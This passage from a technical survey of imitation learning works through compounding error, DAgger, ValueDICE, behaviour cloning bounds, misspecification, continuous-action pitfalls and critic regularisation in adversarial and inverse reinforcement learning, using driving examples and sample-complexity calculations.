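In the road example, a learner that swerves one time in ten spends almost half its time in the ditch, and it does worse on longer drives. Suppose rewards are undiscounted, each drive lasts T steps, and the learner swerves with probability 0.001 at each step on the road. On average it spends 4.8 steps in the ditch when T = 100 and 18.6 when T = 200. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the loss because the learner has twice as many chances to swerve and each swerve leaves it in the ditch for twice as many steps on average.

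This growth is called compounding error. Its severity depends on what the algorithm compares and whose states it uses to do so.

### Three imitation games

Swamy and colleagues treat imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and a critic picks a test function f that distinguishes the learner from the expert. In two versions of the game, f stands for an ordinary Q-function, which is the expected total reward, without an entropy bonus, from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

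In reward matching, f stands for a reward, and the critic compares whole runs:

1/T × { E_expert Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ) − E_learner Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ) }.

Apart from the missing discount, this is the IPM between occupancy measures. In offline Q-matching, f stands for the learner's Q-function. The critic goes through the states in the demonstrations and compares the expert's action with the actions the learner would choose there:

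1/T × E_expert Σₜ { f(sₜ,aₜ) − E[f(sₜ,a)], with a chosen by the learner }.

In interactive Q-matching, f stands for the expert's Q-function, and the comparison takes place in the states the learner visits:

1/T × E_learner Σₜ { E[f(sₜ,a)], with a chosen by the expert, − f(sₜ,aₜ) }.

The best-known interactive algorithm is DAgger, from 2011. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on the labeled states from all rounds so far.

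| Game | Runs the learner? | Queries the expert? | Examples | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | Yes | No | GAIL | O(εT) |
| Offline Q-matching | No | No | Behaviour cloning, ValueDICE | O(εT²) |
| Interactive Q-matching | Yes | Yes | DAgger | O(εHT) |

Here ε is the error that remains in the game after training, H measures how hard mistakes are to repair, and O(εT) means at most a constant times εT.

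### Where the bounds come from

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the critic cannot score above ε against the trained learner. Swamy and colleagues scale the test functions so that all scores fall in a fixed range, which means halving the rewards. The IPM bound then limits the gap in reward matching to 2εT. The factor of 2 reverses the halving, and the factor of T is there because the score is divided by T.

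The Q-matching bounds rest on the performance difference lemma. Let the expert drive for the first t steps and the learner for the rest. Raising t from 0 to T turns the learner's return into the expert's. Each increase of one changes a single decision, in a state that the expert reached, and the learner drives from then on. Adding up the changes gives

J(expert) − J(learner) = E_expert Σₜ { Q_L(sₜ,aₜ) − E[Q_L(sₜ,a)], with a chosen by the learner },

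where Q_L is the learner's Q-function. One decision can affect every remaining step, so Q_L ranges from −T to T, and the scaling divides it by 2T instead of 2. Undoing the scaling gives a gap of at most 2εT².

If the learner drives first and hands over to the expert, the same argument gives

J(expert) − J(learner) = E_learner Σₜ { E[Q_E(sₜ,a)], with a chosen by the expert, − Q_E(sₜ,aₜ) }.

Each term is now the reward lost by making one mistake and then driving as the expert would. The recoverability constant H is an upper bound on that lost reward over all states, actions and Q-functions in the class. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, H is small however long the run is. The gap is then O(εHT), with ε measured relative to the critic's largest possible score.

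### The cliff and the loop

Swamy and colleagues use two small examples to show what these bounds mean. In one, CLIFF, a single wrong action leaves the learner permanently in a bad state, like the ditch. Suppose a learner can swerve only at the first of 100 steps, and loses 1 for every step from then on. If ε = 0.001, reward matching allows it to swerve with probability 0.001, because the critic's comparison includes all the time in the ditch, and the gap is 0.1. In offline Q-matching, the comparison covers 100 decisions, of which only one is imperfect, so the same ε allows a probability of 0.1 and a gap of 10. Both figures ignore constant factors. The quadratic bound therefore describes a gap that can actually occur.

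In LOOP, a mistake takes the learner to a state that no demonstration contains, but the expert's action there would bring it straight back. A cloned learner may therefore keep choosing wrongly until the run ends, whereas an expert who answers queries would show it the correct action. H is 1 in LOOP. In CLIFF, H is about T because even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, and the bound for interactive Q-matching becomes quadratic again.

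The linear bound for reward matching is also weaker than it seems, because the error in the bound can itself grow with T. The learner that swerves with probability 0.001 at every step spends 4.8% of a 100-step drive in the ditch, so its reward-matching error is about 0.048, not 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are permanent, a fixed rate κ of wrong actions can produce a performance gap on the order of κT² under any algorithm. Keeping the gap linear requires a rate that shrinks like 1/T. Reward matching makes the accumulated damage visible during training, but the learner still has to reduce its error rate to that level.

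Reward matching also requires a harder search. A tree-structured task with 20 steps and two actions at each step has about a million possible runs. Reward matching has to choose among all of them, whereas Q-matching makes 20 separate choices between two actions.

*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) analyses an especially simple way of training on the learner's own runs, with a fixed reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. If the learner misses this reward on a fraction κ of its steps, its average true reward per step falls short of the expert's by at most κ(1 + 4τ), for true rewards between 0 and 1. Here τ is the expert's mixing time, roughly how long its state distribution takes to stop depending on where it started. It plays much the same role as H, because a learner that resumes expert behaviour after a mistake needs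 about that long to return to the expert's usual states. The theorem requires a deterministic expert and excludes states from which the learner can never recover.

Swamy and colleagues built one new algorithm for each game and tested them on simulated tasks. Their reward-matching algorithm outperformed GAIL in every environment, and on HalfCheetah it needed far less data than cloning. Their offline algorithm mostly matched cloning and ValueDICE. But cloning also learned a strong policy with enough data, so these tasks caused little compounding error.

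The new interactive algorithm did best on a toy problem in which a drone flies through a forest. The expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger averaged the two directions and flew the drone into the tree, even with the expert's corrections. The new algorithm used test functions that rewarded swerving either way, and its drone made it through the forest.

### ValueDICE: matching distributions without running the learner

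Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to write a divergence between occupancy measures that requires no samples from the learner. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, starts from a standard formula for the KL divergence:

KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E) = max over x of { Σ ρ_L x − log Σ ρ_E eˣ }.

The best x is log(ρ_L/ρ_E), up to a constant. Estimating the first sum would normally mean running the learner after every update. ValueDICE avoids this with a change of variables:

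x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would choose there. As in IQ-Learn, the sum telescopes along the learner's runs to the starting states:

Σ ρ_L x = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

The learner therefore solves

min over π, max over ν of { (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − log Σ ρ_E exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)]) }.

ValueDICE can estimate every term in its objective from starting states, recorded expert transitions and the learner's action probabilities. At the optimum, ν(s,a) is the discounted sum of log(ρ_L/ρ_E) over the rest of the run. This makes ν a Q-function for a penalty on differing from the expert, and the policy update favours actions with low ν. ValueDICE therefore needs neither an explicit reward nor a separate reinforcement-learning step.

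Swamy and colleagues group ValueDICE with behavioral cloning, and the O(εT²) bound applies to it, although its objective, an exact divergence between occupancy measures, might suggest reward matching. The demonstrations do not show where an action the expert never took would lead. The change of variables assumes that log(ρ_L/ρ_E) is bounded, so the expert must sometimes visit every state-action pair that the learner visits. The perfect expert in the road example never swerves, so the assumption fails if the learner does. Outside the data, ν depends only on how the neural network extrapolates.

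With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or outperformed DAC on every simulated robot except Walker2d, while cloning usually failed. With ten, cloning also recovered the expert's performance. Most of these runs mixed a 10% share of the learner's past experience into both the expert's and the learner's distributions. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an exact match remains optimal under this mixture. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object that the mixture changes the original problem, as it can when the learner cannot match the expert exactly.

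Sun and colleagues also criticise the logarithm outside the average over expert data, which biases gradients computed from small batches. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of the bias but found that it did little harm in their experiments. However, *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) trained ValueDICE on HalfCheetah demonstrations from several kinds of expert and found that it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

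### Choosing actions in states the data omit

An algorithm that knows where its actions lead can work out what to do in states that no demonstration contains. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* with a two-step task, which can be restated as a driving problem. A car starts in the left or right lane with equal probability. If the driver steers correctly, the reward is 1 and the car is equally likely to be in either lane at the next step. Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the car goes into the ditch and stays there.

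The learner has two demonstrations. Both start in the left lane, and one moves to the right lane at the second step. Cloning fits a separate policy for each step, so it has no data for the right lane at step one and picks an action at random there. The learner starts in the right lane half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases, losing both rewards. The gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

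Now suppose the learner minimises the total variation distance from the demonstrations, added over both steps, and steers correctly in the right lane at step one with probability β. At step one, β makes no difference. The learner starts in the right lane half the time and the demonstrations never do, so the distance is 0.5 whatever the learner does there. At step two, the learner is in each lane with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the ditch with probability 0.5(1 − β). The demonstrations are in each lane half the time and never in the ditch, so the distance is

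½ × { 2 × |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β) } = (1 − β)/2.

This is zero only when β = 1, so matching the second step forces the learner to act correctly at the first, and the gap is then 0.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version by working backwards from the last step. They consider tasks where every wrong action leads to a permanent bad state and correct actions can lead from any good state to any other. In these tasks, total-variation matching recovers the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, which is an exception because no step follows it. A single demonstration is enough, and the gap is at most 1 however long the task is. The proof assumes the transition rules are known. They call this a stage-coupled analysis because it treats the steps together, while earlier proofs bounded the error at each step separately.

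In a 20-state task of this kind with 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning had a gap of 998.87 and total-variation matching had a gap of 0.71. The single demonstration estimated the expert's true distribution poorly, with an average total variation distance of 0.95 per step, so bounds that depend on the quality of this estimate would have predicted failure.

The simulated robot Hopper, which can also fall irreversibly, behaved in much the same way. The table shows the imitation gap with one demonstration.

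| Steps | Cloning | Total-variation matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

The advantage disappears if actions have no effect on later states. Suppose the car starts in either lane with equal probability and stays there, but four of ten demonstrations happen to start on the left and six on the right. The learner spends 50% of its time on the left whatever it does, compared with 40% in the demonstrations. The total variation distance is the same whether it steers correctly or incorrectly during the extra 10%, so a learner that minimizes this distance may err in one fifth of its drives on the left, whereas cloning would always take the correct action shown in the demonstrations.

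### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that when cloning uses its usual objective, the logarithmic loss, its error often does not grow quadratically with the length of the task. For years, the standard view was that it does, and that interaction was the way to prevent this.

They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and that the expert is deterministic. Let R be the largest possible total reward and n the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

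J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound depends on the task length T only through R and Π. If each step is worth at most 1, then R = T. If the same policy also applies at every step, Π need not grow with T, and the bound is linear in T.

The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that, somewhere along a run of the expert, the learner would have chosen a different action. If they agree throughout, they earn the same reward, and otherwise the learner loses at most R, so the gap is at most Rp. The value of p is the same whether the expert or the learner drives, because the probability that both choose the same action at every step is computed from products of their action probabilities, and swapping the two policies leaves these products unchanged. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without the factor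 of T that the older argument lost at this step. Minimizing the logarithmic loss fits the distribution of entire runs, so p is small given enough demonstrations.

This is consistent with the O(εT²) bound because the two results hold different quantities fixed. Suppose the learner makes one fatal mistake in 1% of 100-step drives, so its average error per step is 0.0001. Offline Q-matching gives a gap of about 0.0001 × 100² = 1, and the whole-run argument gives 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the drives are twice as long, the gap rises to 4 under Swamy and colleagues' analysis, which holds the error per step fixed. Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations instead. If the same policy applies at every step, the bound on the share of faulty drives stays at 1%, the error per step halves, and the gap rises only to 2.

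Their stronger conclusion depends on several conditions. The table shows what can happen without each one, for rewards of up to 1 per step.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The policy class contains the expert | An unavoidable error of ε per step can cost on the order of εT² |
| Steps share one policy, or its parameters | The quadratic cost can return, and DAgger can reduce it if mistakes are recoverable |
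| The expert is deterministic | The demonstrations needed can grow as T², with or without interaction |

The second condition also explains the difference from the analysis by Xu and colleagues, who study cloning with a separate policy for each step. In the two-lane example, one demonstration shows the correct action in the right lane at step two. A cloned policy that ignores the time step would also take that action at step one, and its gap would also be zero.

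When all three conditions hold, even an expert who answers queries cannot improve the dependence on T in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which mistakes are easy to repair. Every algorithm for this task, interactive or not, still has an expected gap of at least a constant times T/n.

They tested the theory on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. After they rescaled rewards so that the expert's total stayed at 1, the gap hardly changed with length on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. The imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert. On a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex policy, the gap grew with length. Xu and colleagues' Hopper results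 are compatible with these because they used unscaled rewards and a single demonstration, which is too little data for the bound to guarantee much.

### Experts the learner cannot copy

Many learners cannot reproduce the expert's policy, however many demonstrations they see. A robot may have shorter limbs than its teacher, or a self-driving car may fail to recognise a hand signal that a person would understand. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied task length from 50 to 450 steps and found that it affected cloning strongly and DAgger less. Foster and colleagues had found that task length had little effect when the learner could represent the expert, so the 2025 paper suggests that misspecification, meaning a policy class that does not contain the expert's policy, may matter more than a shortage of data.

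When a learner cannot match the expert, interaction can help even if errors have no time to accumulate. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds an advantage in tasks with a single decision. The learner has to settle for an imperfect policy, and feedback on its own choices can lead it to a better one.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited computation and known dynamics, distribution matching keeps the performance gap to the expert linear in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For every pair of policies, its algorithm STILE finds the test function that best separates the two, then picks the policy whose averages on all these functions come closest to those of the demonstrations. The performance gap is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the summed absolute difference between the expert's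 occupancy measure and that of the closest available policy, plus an estimation error. But STILE must process every pair, and a class of a million policies has about 500 billion. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can be efficient in the worst case, even if it can query the expert.

GUITAR, a practical algorithm, trains the policy by reinforcement learning from chosen points partway through the task. Earlier methods started these practice runs from the expert's states, which makes the search much easier when the learner can copy the expert. If it can't, starting from those states can waste effort, because a humanoid robot, for example, might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to reach that point.

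When GUITAR practises from the expert's states and has unlimited demonstrations, misspecification contributes at most T × ε_Π to its gap. ε_Π is the difference between the best possible improvement and the best improvement available within the policy class, averaged over the expert's states and in the worst case over rewards. The bound is linear in T only if ε_Π stays bounded as T grows, and ε_Π can be as large as T. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition also does not account for whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

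They then tested starting practice from states the learner can reach. When a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze, GUITAR was the only interactive method that found another route. But its practice states came from an optimal policy for the blocked maze, and a real user would rarely have such a policy. Practicing from reachable states also sped up learning in simulated robots whose limbs differed from the expert's, while cloning did consistently poorly.

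### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues count any difference in action as a disagreement. This works for button presses but not for steering angles, which vary continuously. A deterministic learner that is always a thousandth of a degree off never agrees with a deterministic expert, so p = 1 and the bound is vacuous. A useful guarantee for continuous actions has to show that small errors don't grow into large ones over time.

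Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some tasks with smooth dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on demonstrations has an error when deployed that is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. This happens even though disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the controls are zero and when the expert is in control. The result covers behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction.

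The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations do not distinguish well enough. Each has an expert who keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but fail to imitate either expert. A policy that imitates well on the expert's data therefore destabilises at least one world, where small deviations multiply. A one-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 metres after 100 steps.

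Knowing the dynamics would remove the ambiguity, which is one reason interaction can help. Without interaction, the imitator can escape this construction by using a more complicated policy. One option is action chunking, in which the imitator commits to several actions before observing the state again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of a hard case, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further, but every learned policy still did worse in the long run than applying no control.

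Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies deliberate exploration during data collection as a remedy alongside chunking. If the dynamics may be unstable, however, an algorithm that learns only from expert runs can fail whatever policy class it uses. These failures are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in error on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

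### Noisy experts

Noise in the expert's behaviour can also bring back error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies learners that see only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. Offline imitation can still succeed eventually, but with this exponential dependence, whereas the error of interactive imitation depends at most polynomially on task length, and in some cases not at all. As *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes in its survey of such results, this analysis compares the learner with the clean expert, whereas Foster and colleagues compare it with the policy that produced the data.

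A simple example suggests why interaction matters so much. If noise replaces one action in ten, and every replacement takes the car off the route the expert would follow without noise, only about one in 38,000 100-step demonstrations stays on that route to the end. An interactive learner can drive the route itself and query the expert as often as needed to average out the noise.

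## Few demonstrations: overfitting, regularisation and sample size

Most of the formulas so far contain the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E, which no algorithm observes. An algorithm instead uses the average of n demonstrations, the empirical measure ρ̂_E. A learner can match ρ̂_E closely and still differ from the expert, because some of what it matches is sampling noise.

### Why an exact match is the wrong target

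Suppose a driving task records the car's position to the nearest centimetre across a three-metre road, along with 50 possible speeds and 50 steering angles. That makes 750,000 state-action pairs. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps cover at most 1,000 of them, or 0.13%, and the empirical measure is zero on the rest. Exact matching would bar the learner from every pair not in the demonstrations, although most are missing only by chance. Ho and Ermon relaxed the requirement for this reason.

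Often no policy can match the data exactly. In the earlier example, six of ten demonstrations happened to start in the right lane, and no policy could reproduce that share. The reward-setting algorithm from "How the distance produces a reward" would raise the reward for the right lane in every round and never stop.

In continuous spaces, total variation can't separate good policies from bad ones. If a policy's positions are spread continuously, the recorded points have probability zero under it, so its total variation distance from the sample is 1. This is true of both the expert's own policy and a driver in the ditch, however many demonstrations there are. The best test function is 1 at the recorded points and 0 everywhere else, so it gives every such policy the same score. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same weakness, as it did for the drivers at 1.50 and 1.51 metres. GAIL works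 in continuous spaces only because its neural-network classifier is smoother than the ideal one.

### How much data each class of rewards needs

Let Δₙ be the IPM between the sample and the true expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives a short proof that this error enters the bound on the imitation gap twice. By the triangle inequality, the learner's distance from the expert is at most its distance from the sample plus Δₙ. The learner minimises its distance from the sample and could have chosen the expert's own policy, whose distance from the sample is Δₙ, so the learner's distance from the sample is also at most Δₙ. For any true reward in the class, the imitation gap is therefore at most 2Δₙ/(1 − γ), plus a further term if the learner also receives an entropy bonus.

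With finitely many states and actions, the expected total variation error is at most ½√(m/n), where m is the number of state-action pairs the expert can visit and n is the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 such pairs, reducing this bound to 0.05 takes a million demonstrations.

For a Gaussian kernel, the expected MMD between the sample and the expert is at most 1/√n, whatever the dimension, because the MMD is the length of a difference between averages and each demonstration contributes a vector of length at most 1. For weighted sums of known features, if the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected error is at most √(v/n), where v is the total variance of the feature averages from one demonstration to the next. A few demonstrations are enough if they all have nearly the same average speed, distance to other cars and so on.

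W1 is much harder to estimate in high dimensions. Suppose the expert's visits are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. The points within distance r of a sample point fill a volume of at most (2r)ᵈ, so at most a fraction n(2r)ᵈ of the expert's visits are within r of any of the n sample points. If r is chosen to make this bound ½, at least half of the visits are more than r from every sample point, so W1 between the expert's distribution and the sample is at least r/2.

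In ten dimensions, going from 1,000 sample points to a million halves this lower bound, from 0.117 to 0.059, while the kernel bound falls from 0.032 to 0.001. With n sample points in d dimensions, the error of W1 shrinks like n^(−1/d) when d is above 2, compared with 1/√n in one dimension. For a walking robot, the relevant d can be smaller than the number of sensor readings, because the robot repeats a cycle that fills only a small part of its state space.

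The calculation also gives an example of an overfitted Lipschitz critic, the negative distance to the nearest demonstration. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and it gives even the true expert a low score wherever the demonstrations leave gaps.

A richer class of rewards thus protects against more possible true rewards but needs more data. The kernel bound does not depend explicitly on dimension, but it must be multiplied by the norm of the true reward, which can grow with dimension. For Gaussian kernels, a reward that is a product of one function per coordinate has a norm equal to the product of their norms. If each norm is 1.5, the total is 1.5 in one dimension and about 58 in ten. Neural critics with a slope penalty fall between the kernel and Lipschitz classes, since they cannot represent every Lipschitz function.

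Distribution matching also uses data less efficiently than cloning in some finite tasks. Xu and colleagues compare worst-case bounds for deterministic experts, with S states, T steps, rewards of up to 1 per step and a separate policy for each step. With n demonstrations, the bound on the gap is of order ST²/n for cloning and T√(S/n) for total-variation matching, and they prove that the matching bound cannot be improved in general. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes about ST²/ε demonstrations with cloning and ST²/ε² with matching, so matching has the better bound only for gaps larger than 1.

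With 100 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, a gap of 10 takes 100,000 demonstrations with cloning and 10,000 with matching. A gap of 0.1 takes 10 million with cloning and 100 million with matching. MIMIC-MD, a 2020 algorithm that estimates the expert's distribution more accurately, would need about a million for the smaller gap. These are worst cases, unlike the tasks with irreversible mistakes in which total-variation matching did well with a single demonstration.

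### Restraining the critic in practice

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices affect results. They randomly varied more than 50 choices across ten tasks, which used five walking robots and a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

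They compared seven ways of regularising the critic. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the network can respond to its input, did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (pulling the weights towards zero) were level and only slightly worse. Dropout and weight decay come from supervised learning and have no special connection with W1, so the benefit probably comes more from limiting what the critic can memorise than from the geometry of Lipschitz functions.

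Well-tuned agents performed excellently on the four easier walking robots without explicit regularisation, but regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks. An earlier study concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary, but it tested only one configuration. With no regularisation inside the network, the critic worked best with a learning rate of one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that training this slowly is itself a form of regularisation.

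Human demonstrations made overfitting worse. On the two tasks that had them, critics needed more regularisation, smaller networks and lower learning rates, and they worked better without actions as input. The demonstrators could stop when they considered the task complete, but the agent always ran for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. GAIL's reward outperformed AIRL's on these tasks, although AIRL's was better with demonstrations from trained policies. Orsini and colleagues attribute GAIL's advantage to the penalty for visiting states the demonstrator never visited, which is finite under GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence but infinite under AIRL's KL divergence. Two tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but most studies of imitation algorithms use no human data.

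The infinite penalty is also a problem for IQ-Learn. The theoretical version penalises the squared reward only on the expert's data, so the best critic is proportional to (ρ_E − ρ_L)/ρ_E, which falls without limit wherever the learner goes and the expert does not. With few demonstrations, this happens almost everywhere the learner goes. IQ-Learn's code for continuous control also penalised the squared reward on the learner's data, which worked much better but had no theoretical justification.

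Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, supply the theory. With equal weight on both sources of data, the critic maximises

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_L) r − (c/2) Σ (ρ_E + ρ_L) r².

Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_L(s,a)) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_L(s,a)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the road example with c = 1, the learner that swerves one time in ten gets 0.36 for going straight and −1 for swerving or sitting in the ditch. The corresponding distance is the χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner, which is also bounded.

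Completing the square turns the problem into ordinary regression, in which LS-IQ fits the critic to a target of 1/c on expert data and −1/c on learner data. This also bounds the long-run values. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, any discounted sum of these rewards lies between −100 and 100, so LS-IQ can clip estimates outside this range. LS-IQ also corrects the policy update. Part of the penalty depends on where the learner goes, so the learner should maximise r + (c/2)r² plus its entropy bonus, but the earlier code left out the squared term. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that LS-IQ outperformed earlier algorithms, especially on tasks that can end early, where IQ-Learn had treated everything after the end as worth zero.

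The squared penalty limits how large the reward can get, but not how sharply it can change between nearby points. On a finite sample in a continuous space, the ideal critic is still 1/c at each recorded expert point and −1/c at each learner point, however close together the points are. LS-IQ therefore relies on the network to generalise smoothly between them.

### Two penalties and a faster rate

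A squared penalty can also reduce the effect of sampling error. For example, suppose the critic chooses a single reward r between −1 and 1 to maximise rm, where m is the true difference between the expert's average and the learner's. Without a penalty, the best choice is 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as m. If sampling error reverses the sign, the critic loses 2|m|. This happens mainly when m is about as small as the error, so the loss is of order 1/√N with N demonstrations. If we subtract a penalty of ½αr², the best choice becomes m/α, and the loss from using an estimate m̂ instead of m is (m̂ − m)²/(2α). This loss is proportional to the square of the sampling error, so it is of order 1/N.

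In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to both the reward and the policy. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, puts a squared penalty of strength α on the reward, averaged over expert and learner data as in LS-IQ. It also penalises the policy by τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, which may be a cloned policy or a random one. If the reference is uniformly random, this penalty is equivalent to the usual entropy bonus.

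Each training episode has two stages. In the first, the algorithm estimates values by regression on all past episodes, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for actions whose values are still uncertain. It then reweights the reference policy by exp(value/τ) to get a new policy, which it runs for one episode. In the second stage, it adjusts the reward to separate the new episode from the demonstrations, with a penalty for changing the reward on data it has already seen. After K episodes, it returns the average of the K rewards and one of the K policies, chosen at random.

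The regularised gap is the amount the critic could gain by changing its reward plus the amount the learner could gain by changing its policy, with both penalties included. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for fixed penalties, this gap is of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the task's length and complexity. The result holds for both stochastic and deterministic experts.

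A regularised gap of zero means only that neither side can improve its *penalised* score. In the road example, a learner with an entropy bonus of β = 1 spent 14.7% of its time in the ditch, even with perfect knowledge of the expert. Such a learner can have a regularised gap of zero while its return is well below the expert's.

Removing the penalties shows how much they can hide. If the true reward is in the class and lies between −1 and 1, then over T steps

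imitation gap ≤ regularised gap + αT/2 + τκ,

where κ is the expert's total KL divergence from the reference policy over a run. More data reduce only the first term. Shrinking α and τ reduces the other two, but the bound on the first grows like 1/α and 1/τ. Even the best compromise, with α of order 1/√N, gives an imitation gap of order 1/√N, the ordinary slow rate. Zhou and colleagues accordingly say that their result does not contradict known lower bounds for the ordinary gap.

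Two other algorithms that they cite do bound the ordinary gap for general function classes. OPT-AIL (2024) plans optimistically about uncertain actions, and MB-AIL (2026) learns a model of the transitions. In the worst case, each needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations and 1/ε² episodes of interaction, although MB-AIL needs fewer when the task has little randomness.

### When inverse reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood

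Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse two ways of fitting a reward to n demonstrations of T steps, without discounting. Min-max IRL chooses the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the soft-optimal policy. For one run, the shortfall is

J*(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ),

where J*(r) is the highest achievable expected reward plus entropy bonus. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy π_r makes the recorded actions most probable. It is cloning restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class.

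The two criteria are nearly the same. By the earlier formula for soft-optimal policies, β log π_r(a|s) is r(s,a) plus the expected soft value of the next state, minus V(s). Adding this up along a run gives

−β Σₜ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ) = J*(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + luck.

Luck is the total amount by which the states that came up, including the starting state, were better than expected. It averages zero over the expert's runs, so with unlimited data both methods have the same solutions. If the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, luck is always zero, and the methods agree on every finite dataset too. Generating text from a fixed prompt is an example, because adding a given word to a text has only one possible result.

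With random dynamics, chance outcomes in the demonstrations can distort the reward that min-max IRL learns. Suppose a car driving straight on ice skids into the ditch one time in ten, but none of a handful of short demonstrations includes a skid. The demonstrations then spend more time on the road than any policy could on average, so min-max IRL overstates the reward for being there. Maximum likelihood depends only on which actions the expert chose in the states that came up, so it uses the data more efficiently. But it is harder to optimise under random dynamics, because its objective is generally not convex in the reward, while that of min-max IRL always is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be efficient with both data and computation.

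Cloning over an ordinary class of policies is also a form of min-max IRL, in which the reward class consists of β log π for each policy π, provided these logarithms are bounded. Every state has a soft value of zero under such a reward, as in the "log-probabilities only" row of the earlier table, so there is no luck and the equivalence holds on any dataset, with any dynamics. The choice between cloning and IRL is therefore partly a choice of reward class.

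### Learning linear rewards at rate 1/n

For min-max IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a fast rate. They assume that different weights always produce different behaviour. Once n is large enough, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

KL(expert runs ‖ learner runs) ≤ KL(expert runs ‖ best available runs) + d*/(βn),

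plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². The first term on the right is zero if some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. In that case, d* equals βd under deterministic dynamics, so the error is of order d/n. Luck in the transitions makes d* larger.

The squared error in the weights also falls like 1/n when errors are counted only to the extent that they affect behaviour. A matching lower bound shows that, under deterministic dynamics, no method can learn the weights faster, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound requires more demonstrations before it applies when the expert is less random or when some feature weights barely affect behaviour.

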